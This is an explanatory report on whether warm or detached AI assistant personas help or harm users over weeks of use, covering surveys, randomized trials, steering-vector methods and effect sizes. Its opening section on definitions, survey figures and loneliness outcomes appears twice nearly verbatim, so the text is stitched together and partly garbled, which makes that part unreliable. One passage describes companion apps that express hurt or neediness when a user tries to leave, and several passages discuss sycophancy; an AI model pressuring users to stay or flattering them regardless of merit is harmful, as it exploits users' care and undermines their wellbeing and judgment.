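# Measuring the long-term welfare effects of warm and detached AI assistant personas

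## What is being compared, and what would count as a welfare effect

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and helps with tasks in ordinary language. Its persona is the consistent way it addresses users. Developers set the persona through written instructions, training, or changes to the model's internal activity as it runs. A warm persona expresses care, personality and interest in the user. A detached persona is polite, formal and impersonal and avoids building a relationship, though it need not be hostile or unhelpful. The question is which of the two leaves people better off after weeks or months of use.

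Suppose someone tells an assistant that their manager harshly criticized their report in front of the whole team and wants a new version by Friday. A warm assistant might answer: "Oh no, in front of everyone? I'd have been mortified. Let's sort this out together. Tonight, write down every objection you can remember. Tomorrow, ask your manager which two matter most, and fix those first. Come back and tell me how it goes." A detached assistant might answer: "Write down every objection you can remember. Tomorrow, ask your manager which two matter most, and fix those first."

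Both replies give the same advice, but the warm one adds sympathy, a claim to a human-like feeling, an offer of company and an invitation to return. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call the full combination relationship-seeking: warmth together with human-like cues, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Neither reply takes the user's side against the manager. A reply that called the report excellent without seeing it would add sycophancy. An assistant is sycophantic when it affirms a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it, and it can do so in any tone.

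Many people send messages like this one. Before their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who reported some companionship use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for it and 5% had used products designed for companionship. Respondents could tick several products, according to a chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey and gives the base for these percentages. The 68% is therefore a little over a fifth of the full sample. The persona of a general-purpose assistant still matters a good deal, because far more of the people who turn to AI for company use these assistants than use companion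 apps.

American figures are roughly similar. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, and that a third of those users consider their AI a friend. The survey's categories include amusement and personal advice, so the two countries' figures are not strictly comparable.

### Outcomes that can move separately

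We can assess whether users are better off by measuring their loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence, problematic use, mood and wellbeing. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as a painful feeling that arises from a gap between the connections people want and the ones they have, and social isolation as an objective lack of connections. Because of this difference, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness and contact with people separately in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They also measured emotional dependence and problematic use.

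| Outcome | Meaning | Someone who would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | The felt lack of connection | Has a full calendar and feels that nobody knows them |
| Social isolation | Little contact with people | Speaks to hardly anyone all week, and may not mind |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling that one needs the assistant, and distress without it | Becomes anxious when the service goes down |
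| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life | Chats until three in the morning and misses work |
| Momentary mood | How good or bad one feels right now | Ends a conversation more cheerful than before it |
| Lasting wellbeing | How life has felt over recent weeks | Has felt calm and interested in things most days |

Under WHO's definition, loneliness is the gap between the contact people want and the contact they have, so it can fall without isolation falling. An assistant could narrow the gap by encouraging someone to ring a friend, which would raise the contact they have, or by satisfying their wish for company, which would lower the contact they want. Both people would report less loneliness, but the second might see fewer people than before. Fang and colleagues observed a pattern of this kind. Over 28 days of daily chatbot use, their participants became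 slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Because every participant used a chatbot, the season or the holidays could account for both changes.

Loneliness can change without a detectable change in broader wellbeing. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely and met more people in person, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. One possible reason is that two weeks is long enough for people to have more conversations, but may be too short for those conversations to change their general sense of how life is going, which also depends on work, health and money.

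Mood can also improve without an improvement in wellbeing. In the UK trial, relationship-seeking models made people feel better just after a conversation, but produced no detectable gain in psychosocial health a month later. Relief from loneliness can also accompany compulsive use. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study of companion-chatbot users that identified a type it called "satisfied dependents", who reported both lower loneliness and more problematic use.

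## What is being compared, and what would count as a welfare effect

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have a persona, a consistent manner of addressing users. Developers set it through written instructions, through training, or by altering the model's internal activity as it runs. A warm persona expresses care, personality and interest in the user. A detached persona is polite, formal and impersonal and avoids building a relationship, though it can still be helpful. The question is which persona leaves people better off after weeks or months of use.

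Suppose someone tells an assistant that their manager harshly criticized their report in front of the whole team and wants a new version by Friday. A warm assistant might answer: "Oh no, in front of everyone? I'd have been mortified. Let's sort this out together. Tonight, write down every objection you can remember. Tomorrow, ask your manager which two matter most, and fix those first. Come back and tell me how it goes." A detached assistant might answer: "Write down every objection you can remember. Tomorrow, ask your manager which two matter most, and fix those first."

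Both replies give the same advice, but the warm one adds sympathy, a claim to a human-like feeling, an offer of company and an invitation to return. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) calls this combination relationship-seeking, meaning warmth together with human-like cues, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Neither reply takes the user's side against the manager. A reply that called the report excellent without seeing it would add sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it, and which can occur in any tone.

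Before their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among people who reported some companionship use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% had used products designed for companionship, according to a chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey. Respondents could tick several products. The 68% amounts to a little over a fifth of the full sample. People who turn to AI for company mostly use ordinary assistants, so the persona question matters well beyond companion apps.

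American figures are roughly similar. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, and that a third of those users consider their AI a friend. The survey's categories include amusement and personal advice, so the two countries' figures are not strictly comparable.

### Outcomes that can move separately

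In this report, users are better off if they improve on measurable outcomes, namely loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence, problematic use, mood and wellbeing. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as a painful feeling that arises from a gap between the connections people want and the ones they have, and social isolation as an objective lack of connections. Because these are different things, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness and contact with people separately in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, along with emotional dependence and problematic use.

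| Outcome | Meaning | Someone who would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | The felt lack of connection | Has a full calendar and feels that nobody knows them |
| Social isolation | Little contact with people | Speaks to hardly anyone all week, and may not mind |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling that one needs the assistant, and distress without it | Becomes anxious when the service goes down |
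| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life | Chats until three in the morning and misses work |
| Momentary mood | How good or bad one feels right now | Ends a conversation more cheerful than before it |
| Lasting wellbeing | How life has felt over recent weeks | Has felt calm and interested in things most days |

Loneliness can fall while isolation rises, because WHO defines loneliness as a gap between the social contact people want and the contact they have. An assistant could narrow that gap by encouraging someone to ring a friend, or by satisfying their wish for company so that they want less contact with others. In the second case, the person would report less loneliness but might see fewer people than before. Fang and colleagues observed a similar pattern: over 28 days of daily chatbot use, their participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized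 slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for both changes.

Loneliness can also change without a detectable change in wellbeing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely and met more people in person, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. One possible reason is that people can have more conversations within two weeks, but how they feel about their lives also depends on work, health and money, which may change little in that time.

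A better mood does not necessarily mean better wellbeing. In the UK trial, relationship-seeking models improved people's mood during conversations but produced no detectable gain in psychosocial health after a month. Relief from loneliness can also occur alongside compulsive use. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study of companion-chatbot users in which one type, the "satisfied dependents", reported both lower loneliness and more problematic use.

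A welfare effect here is a difference in users' wellbeing that persists when they are not using the app. Liking one reply better does not count, and a brief lift in mood counts only if it lasts or accumulates. Lasting outcomes can also conflict. If a warm persona made people a little less lonely and a little more dependent, we would have no formula for deciding whether they were better off. The answer would depend on how bad dependence is, and researchers disagree about that. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that users of companion apps show all the established markers of attachment, including distress at separation, and that attachment can be good for people. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies, which concludes that the evidence falls short of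 showing either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. "Dependence" is therefore best read as a questionnaire score, not a diagnosis. Dependence is still risky because the service can change or fail. During an outage of the companion app Character.AI, the UK AI Security Institute counted over 30 times the usual hourly number of posts in a forum for the app's users, and many posts during outages described anxiety or restlessness.

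### What warmth and detachment might do

Warm personas might improve welfare by comforting people. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling, watching YouTube or talking to a task-focused assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seems to explain most of the relief, which continued over a week of daily use but did not grow from one session to the next. De Freitas also cites a study in which texting every day with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, although the human pairs had also met briefly face to face.

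Warmth may also help people open up. Someone too embarrassed to tell a colleague about the meeting might tell a kind assistant, and after putting it into words once, might find it easier to tell a friend. In the best case, the assistant leads its users back to other people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a six-week randomized trial (2026) across several institutions, offers some support for that hope. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students who had a wellbeing app. The researchers suspect that the app helped by urging real-world actions, such as expressing gratitude to someone. But a detached assistant could urge the same actions, so the trial is evidence for the advice more than for a warm tone.

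One worry about warm personas is displacement, in which the assistant provides time or help that would otherwise have come from people. Someone who spends an hour telling an assistant about their manager, for example, doesn't spend that hour telling a partner or a friend. De Freitas adds a less obvious route. Some companion apps express hurt or neediness when a user tries to leave. This appeals to the user's wish to look after others, so leaving means abandoning someone who appears to need them as well as giving up a comfort. A warm persona need not behave this way, but one that professes feelings is closer to doing so than one that doesn't.

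Warmth might also make human company seem demanding by comparison, since friends get tired, interrupt and have bad days. The nearest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). After three weeks, people who had discussed personal matters with an AI that agreed with them were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used a neutral one, though they spent no less time with others. The researchers gave both versions the same instructions on tone, so the result concerns agreement and doesn't show whether warmth alone has the same effect.

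Detachment can also help or harm users. An assistant that professes no feelings gives users less to become attached to and no reason to feel guilty about ending a conversation. But a user in real distress, with nobody else awake to talk to, gets only a list of steps. Users may also not notice what they are missing. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people exercise-coaching chatbots with different levels of empathy. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the non-empathetic one as more engaging and useful, yet the more empathetic versions were associated with larger average increases in step counts. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence.

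An assistant with a businesslike tone may also displace contact with people. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and giving it up still led to more contact with people. Some said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. If people have less contact with each other because an assistant is useful, warm and detached versions will reduce contact equally, and comparing them will not reveal this effect.

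### Random assignment, effect sizes and intervals

Suppose a company let its users pick a persona, and found three months later that those who had picked the warm one were lonelier than those who had picked the detached one. The warm persona might have made them lonelier, or lonely people might have been more likely to pick it. The second possibility is called confounding, which means that a third factor, here prior loneliness, influences both the choice of persona and the outcome, and so distorts the association between them.

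Random assignment deals with this by taking the choice away from participants. A computer assigns each participant at random to one of the trial's groups, or arms. Because the assignment doesn't depend on loneliness, age, shyness or recent divorce, the arms will be alike on average in these traits and in those nobody thought to measure. If the arms later differ by more than chance would produce, the assigned persona caused the difference.

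In an observational study, by contrast, researchers record what people do without assigning anything. They can adjust statistically for differences they have measured, for example by comparing only people who started out equally lonely, but not for differences they haven't measured, such as whether a friend moved away in the second month. Observational studies are still useful because researchers can follow far more people, for far longer, in ordinary life.

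Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers often express results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another on an outcome:

$$\text{SD effect} = \frac{\text{average in the warm arm} - \text{average in the detached arm}}{\text{standard deviation of the outcome}}$$

In Zhao and colleagues' study, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD. On the eight-question loneliness scale that Fang and colleagues used, which runs from 1 to 4, participants averaged 2.22 with an SD of 0.77, so 0.10 SD would be about 0.08 points. That is roughly what would happen if six people in ten changed one of their eight answers by one step. A person in the middle of the range would become less lonely than about 54% of people. This effect is small on average, but it could be large for some people. The same 0.10 SD would result if nine people in ten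 did not change at all and the tenth changed by a full standard deviation.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Loosely, it is the range of effects that are plausible given the data. For social health, a composite of loneliness and social connectedness, Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of relationship-seeking at 0.04 SD, with an interval from -0.02 to 0.10. This range includes a slight harm, no effect, and a benefit of up to 0.10 SD. It makes a large average effect in either direction over four weeks implausible. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers have to say how small is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit.

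### How long "long-term" is at present

In randomized comparisons of personas, "long-term" currently means about four weeks. Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted four weeks, as did Fang and colleagues' comparison of neutral and emotionally engaging voices. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared a chatbot with word games, lasted 21 days, with a follow-up survey four weeks later. The longest randomized persona comparison published by December 2026 appears to be Li and colleagues' six-week study of exercise coaching. It did not focus on loneliness, and each participant tried several versions, so nobody used a single version for all six weeks.

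Observational studies have followed users for up to about a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom responded to a follow-up survey an average of 12 months later.

The missing months matter because some effects are slow. In Zhao and colleagues' study, differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy appeared only two weeks after the two-week study period ended. A friendship could take six months to lapse after the phone calls stop. No persona trial so far has run long enough to detect that, and in a twelve-month survey the loss would be mixed up with the effects of everything else that had happened to the person since.

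## Building a warm and a detached version of the same assistant

A persona trial needs two assistants that differ in manner and in as little else as possible. The two replies to the person with the harsh manager gave identical advice, but a real model told to be formal may also give less advice. If its users then ended up lonelier, researchers couldn't tell whether less sympathy or less advice was the cause.

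### Prompts, voice, fine-tuning and steering

The cheapest method is a system prompt, a written instruction that the developer puts before every conversation. It works on any model, including the newest closed ones, and other researchers can read its exact wording. But an instruction to be formal may also shorten the replies, and instructions to be "slightly warm" and "fairly warm" may produce the same behavior. Users can also change the model's manner. OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's personality settings warns that saved memories, and instructions given during a conversation, can override the chosen style. In a trial, the people who ask for a different manner will mostly be those who dislike the one they were assigned, so the difference between the arms would shrink for them.

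*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) points out that voice also conveys a persona. If software reads a fixed text aloud, a developer can change the pace and intonation without changing the words. In a live conversation, the words usually change too. Fang and colleagues, for instance, used written prompts to make ChatGPT's voice mode neutral or engaging. Speech also affects where and how long people use an assistant, since few will discuss their loneliness aloud on a train. A fair test therefore compares a warm voice with a detached voice, rather than with detached text.

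Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the manner the developer wants. The model then keeps that manner without being instructed to. But the extra training can change much more than tone, including the model's accuracy and which requests it refuses. Each degree of warmth also needs its own training run.

Steering changes a language model's activations while it runs. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent the text so far. The developer adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer to strengthen a trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait. Scaling the vector first controls the strength of the effect. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so people outside the company can't use it on a closed model.

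*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the expression of a trait typically peaks at moderate steering strength and then declines, while coherence and relevance keep falling as strength increases. A prompt can also override a steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model had to pick the five statements out of ten that best described it. When the prompt described an extroverted character, steering had no observable effect on the choices at any strength.

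Steering and fine-tuning can amount to nearly the same thing. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that researchers trained to prefer risky or safe options. They lightly fine-tuned a single component, which simply learned to add one fixed vector, and they could also train such a vector directly.

### How the UK trial made warmth into a dose

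The simplest way to compute a vector is by subtraction. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this method, taking the difference between a model's average activations over replies that showed a trait and its average activations over replies that did not. Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained their vector instead.

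The researchers first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B write 5,510 test cases. Each contained a user's message, such as a request for facts or emotional support, and two replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Another model scored every case for correctness, relevance and naturalness, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored at least 7 out of 10. They split longer conversations at each of the assistant's turns and made two training examples from each split, one with a warm history and one with a detached history, so the vector had to work regardless of how the assistant had behaved so far.

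Training looks for a vector that makes the warm reply more likely and the detached reply less likely when the developer adds it, and does the reverse when the developer subtracts it. The model's own weights stay as they were. Written as a formula, the task is to find the vector $v$ that minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_T \mid A(q)+dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid A(q))} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_O \mid A(q)+dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid A(q))}\right)\right]$$

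Here $q$ is the user's message, $r_T$ is the relationship-seeking reply and $r_O$ is the relationship-avoiding one. $A(q)$ is the activations at the chosen layer, and $\pi$ is the probability that the rest of the model assigns to a reply. Each fraction is the ratio of a reply's probability with the vector to its probability without it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which the researchers set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model can move from the original. The value of $d$ is +1 or -1 with equal probability, chosen at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs and random choices of $d$.

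Suppose $d$ is +1, and the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the detached one. The expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.69 without the vector to 0.63 with it. When $d$ is -1, the procedure subtracts the vector, and the loss falls only if the detached reply becomes more likely relative to the warm one. Training therefore produces a single vector that works in both directions.

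The researchers still had to decide which layer to add it to. They trained candidates at nine layers of Llama-3.1-70B, between layer 9 and layer 41, and at seven layers of a smaller Llama. They first tried multipliers from -20 to +20, but the text stayed reasonably stable only between about -2 and +2. GPT-4o then graded replies within that range. Layer 31 of the larger model scored best when the researchers gave equal weight to a steep rise in relationship-seeking as the multiplier grew and to little loss of coherence. Middle layers generally worked better than early ones, which process low-level features of the text, or late ones, which are close to the final output.

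The trial used the multiplier $\lambda$ as the dose. Llama ran with $A(q)+\lambda v$ in place of $A(q)$, and each participant was in an arm with $\lambda$ set to -1, -0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. At 0, the vector had no effect.

### Checking the dose on people, and against prompts

A grading model may not rate warmth the way users do, so Kirk and colleagues ran a calibration study with 297 people before the trial. Each participant read three ready-made conversations, one from the unsteered model and one from a model steered in each direction, and then chatted with a model at a random dose. They rated each conversation on six scales for relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and on three for coherence. They also ranked replies and live models from most to least relationship-seeking.

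Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the multiplier, and coherence showed no significant linear trend between -1 and +1. The researchers also tested -1.5 and +1.5 but saw signs of degradation there, so they kept the trial within ±1. The steady rise is good evidence that people notice differences in the multiplier, but the evidence on quality is weaker. The lack of a significant trend among 297 people doesn't by itself rule out a loss of coherence large enough to matter. In addition, the coherence scales covered clarity and grammar, and an assistant can write clearly and grammatically while giving bad advice.

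The researchers also compared steering with prompting. They wrote instructions for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that described as many levels of relationship-seeking as they had used in steering. GPT-4o then graded the replies to 245 test items on a ten-point rubric. Steered Llama's score rose by 2.39 points per unit of the multiplier. For an equivalent step in the instructions, Claude's score rose by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78.

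That comparison favours steering, though the real advantage may be smaller than the reported one. The three models differ in more than the method, and Llama itself was not tested with prompts. GPT-4o's grades had also helped to select the steering vector, whereas the prompts were not selected in this way. Results also depend heavily on the kind of vector. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods on the small Llama-3.1-8B at an equal coherence score of 80. A constant vector from simple subtraction scored 49.8 for expressing the desired traits, and a method that imitates the effect of a prompt scored 99.1. When the researchers required text as coherent as prompting produces, the scores fell to 30.2 and 76.5.

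Kirk and colleagues' second reason for preferring steering was that participants might ask a prompted assistant to behave differently. They had simulated users make such requests and report that the steered model kept its manner better than the prompted ones did. But they ran this test at multipliers of -1.5 and +1.5. Steering in the +0.5 arm was only a third as strong, so participants there might have found it easier to get the model to drop its manner. A builder should repeat the test at the multipliers participants will get.

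### When "cold" also means "worse"

ChatGPT's settings show how easily advice changes along with tone. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that choosing less warmth should keep replies as long and as complete as before, and gives two sample answers to a request for job-interview tips. Both are 26 words long, but the cooler one is arguably more useful. The warm one opens with encouragement and recommends having a few strong stories, practising aloud and being curious about the team. The cooler one also tells the user to research the company and confirm the logistics.

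In OpenAI's samples for its personality presets, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The "Efficient" preset replies that the user can't conclude anything without more data. "Friendly" also suggests putting the thought aside for a while. A trial comparing these two presets would test the effect of that advice as well as the friendliness.

An assistant can be cold and still competent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied warmth and competence separately, at three levels each. More warmth made the assistant seem more human, while competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models almost equally helpful, 0.2 points apart on a 100-point scale. The similar ratings are reassuring,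 but people often misjudge whether advice is sound.

The warm version's text can also degrade sooner than the detached version's. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text from the model Qwen2.5-7B degraded sooner when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, and that a standard test of instruction-following did not detect the early signs. A high coherence score does not mean an answer is correct either, since the rubric in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. A builder therefore has to check properties such as coherence and accuracy separately, at every steering strength.

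| Property | How the two versions can come apart | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One version makes more mistakes | Put the same questions to both; have experts grade the answers with the tone edited out |
| Length | Sympathy adds words, or formality removes steps | Count words and pieces of advice separately |
| Coherence | Strong steering garbles the text | Use human readers as well as automated scores |
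| Memory | One version refers back to earlier chats more often | Store the same information for both and count the references |
| Willingness to help | The detached version turns away personal questions | Compare refusals of ordinary personal requests |
| Safety behaviour | One version misses a crisis or encourages a risky plan | Run identical crisis scripts and have clinicians review the replies |

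Some differences between the two versions will be hard to remove. Expressing sympathy takes words, so making replies equally long means padding the detached one or cutting advice from the warm one. It is better to match the advice and report the difference in length. Users can also perceive a difference in memory when there is none. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants whose assistant had no record of earlier chats, those with relationship-seeking models rated it 13 points higher on a 100-point scale of how well it seemed to remember them. Sycophancy may also rise with warmth and needs to be measured separately.

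The two versions need to be compared over whole conversations, not just single replies. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared eight models with human supporters in conversations where the user's disclosures grew deeper, grew shallower, or rose and fell in depth. The gap between models and people in relationship-building behaviour changed during the conversation, and how it changed depended on the pattern of disclosure. Two versions might therefore seem well matched on the first message but less so after the user mentions something personal, such as a divorce.

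It also matters what the raters have to answer. Dregger and colleagues found that a standard questionnaire for human personality gave unreliable results when people applied it to chatbots. Plain scales, such as cold to warm, are safer. A pair of personas is ready for a trial if it meets these conditions:

- Raters who don't know the settings can tell the versions apart over whole conversations, and describe the detached one as polite.
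- Experts who see only the advice find no difference larger than a limit the builder set beforehand.
- Both versions pass the same safety scripts, including long conversations with a distressed user.
- Each version keeps its manner when a user asks it to change, at the doses the trial will use.
- The builder can keep the model, prompts and memory system fixed until the last participant finishes.

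The last condition is hard to meet with a commercial product. Mirchandani (2026) reports in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* that OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more conversational in June 2026. If a trial had used the default model throughout that month, its treatment would have changed partway through.

### From doses to the assistants people use

To relate the steering multipliers to assistants people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose with release date by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). The researchers then scored their steered Llama in the same way to find the multiplier that matched. The median 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of about 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39), which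 is between the trial's unsteered arm and its +0.5 arm.

The models are matched only on a total score, which one might reach by joking and another by claiming to have feelings. These behaviors could affect a lonely person quite differently.

There appears to be no newer scoring on the same rubric, but other evidence runs into 2026. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed 825,000 ChatGPT exchanges, dated December 2022 to January 2026, that 300 users had donated. The rate at which ChatGPT presented itself in human-like terms doubled over the period. Part of the rise may be due to the donors, who were all committed users with at least 100 conversations each and who increasingly raised health and other sensitive topics. Kirk and colleagues' scoring avoids this problem by using fixed prompts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, found no significant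 increase in sycophancy across models released since 2024.

ChatGPT users can now also adjust its warmth themselves. ChatGPT offers a default style and six other personalities, including Friendly, Professional and Efficient. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added a separate warmth setting, with the options More, Default and Less, on December 19, 2025. OpenAI says the personalities don't change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules. The warmth setting gives researchers something close to a ready-made pair of personas, provided that the trial assigns it at random and checks the advice given at each setting. Nobody has published how its three options correspond to Kirk and colleagues' multiplier.

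In short text conversations, steered Llama-3.1-70B can reproduce roughly the degree of relationship-seeking that people met in a typical 2025 assistant. It is a much weaker stand-in for everything else about today's assistants that might make someone attached to an assistant or dependent on it. Trial participants typed to it for five to ten minutes each weekday. By September 2026, OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra and agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, for a product with 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Someone whose assistant also runs their calendar may depend on it even if it writes coldly. A more capable model might also express warmth more aptly, so that people would welcome a degree of warmth that seemed overdone from Llama.

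A company can narrow this gap by steering its own current model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so commercial assistants probably also have the representations needed to build such a vector. Outside researchers can't access those activations and would have to rely on prompts or on the settings the company offers.

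## Choosing what the warm persona is compared with

Researchers also have to decide what else to compare the two personas with, because a trial measures only the effects of what differs between its groups. If everyone in a trial chats with an AI for ten minutes a day and only the tone varies, the trial can measure the effect of the tone but not the effect of chatting with an AI.

For a group's average score on any outcome, the comparisons add up like this:

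$$\text{warm} - \text{none} = (\text{warm} - \text{detached}) + (\text{detached} - \text{none})$$

Suppose that after three months, people with the warm version are 0.05 SD lonelier than they would have been without any assistant, and people with the detached version are 0.15 SD lonelier. A trial that compared only the two personas would show that people with the warm one were 0.10 SD less lonely than people with the detached one. The developer might then advertise an assistant that eases loneliness, although both versions increase it. A company that will release an assistant in any case mostly needs the comparison between the two personas. Someone deciding whether to use the warm assistant at all, or a doctor deciding whether to recommend it, needs the comparison with no assistant.

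### A detached version of the assistant

An experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) lets us calculate both brackets. The researchers randomly assigned 1,381 people to chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The companion, Jessie, was caring and friendly. The assistant would help with any topic but was prompted to be formal and concise and to avoid personal interaction. The third chatbot could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, then rated how heard they had felt.

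| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change | Feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | -8.7 | 70.6 |
| Formal assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | -2.1 | 24.9 |
| Limited chatbot | 36.6 | 37.1 | +0.5 | 11.5 |

Loneliness fell by 9.2 points more with the companion than with the limited chatbot, and by 2.6 points more with the formal assistant than with the limited chatbot. The companion's manner therefore accounts for at most the remaining 6.6 points. De Freitas and colleagues report this 6.6-point difference as 0.38 SD, but they divided it by the standard deviation of the changes in loneliness. Dividing by the standard deviation of loneliness itself, as for the other SD effects here, gives about 0.23 SD.

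In a further experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had influenced the answers. The companion group was again less lonely, scoring 25.6 compared with 36.9 for the limited chatbot group. There was no other comparison group, so the result supports the finding that the companion relieves loneliness but provides no new evidence on how warm and formal manners compare.

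Even the 6.6 points can't be attributed to tone alone. The formal assistant had no human name, told users it was "processing" their request, and labelled every message as the output of an AI system. Participants also rated its performance at 69 out of 100, against 82 for the companion. The two versions therefore differed in how machine-like and competent they seemed, as well as in warmth. The experiment also measured momentary relief, because participants gave their ratings straight after a 15-minute chat.

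An advantage of comparing two personas is that both groups will expect about the same benefit from their assistant if neither knows that another version exists. When the comparison group receives nothing, people given a chatbot may report feeling better partly because they think they should.

### Carrying on as usual

Researchers can test whether using an assistant has any effect by comparing people who are asked to use one with people who are not. The largest trial of this kind, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The study included 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Compared with the control group, those who had the conversations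 became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often. Yet on average they described the conversations as pleasant.

These results seem to conflict with the slight fall in loneliness that Fang and colleagues found, but their study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the fall could have had other causes. In a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, one group chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only answered questions about loneliness. The control group's loneliness still fell by about 1.4 points a day, and the researchers suggest this may be because a daily check-in can feel caring.

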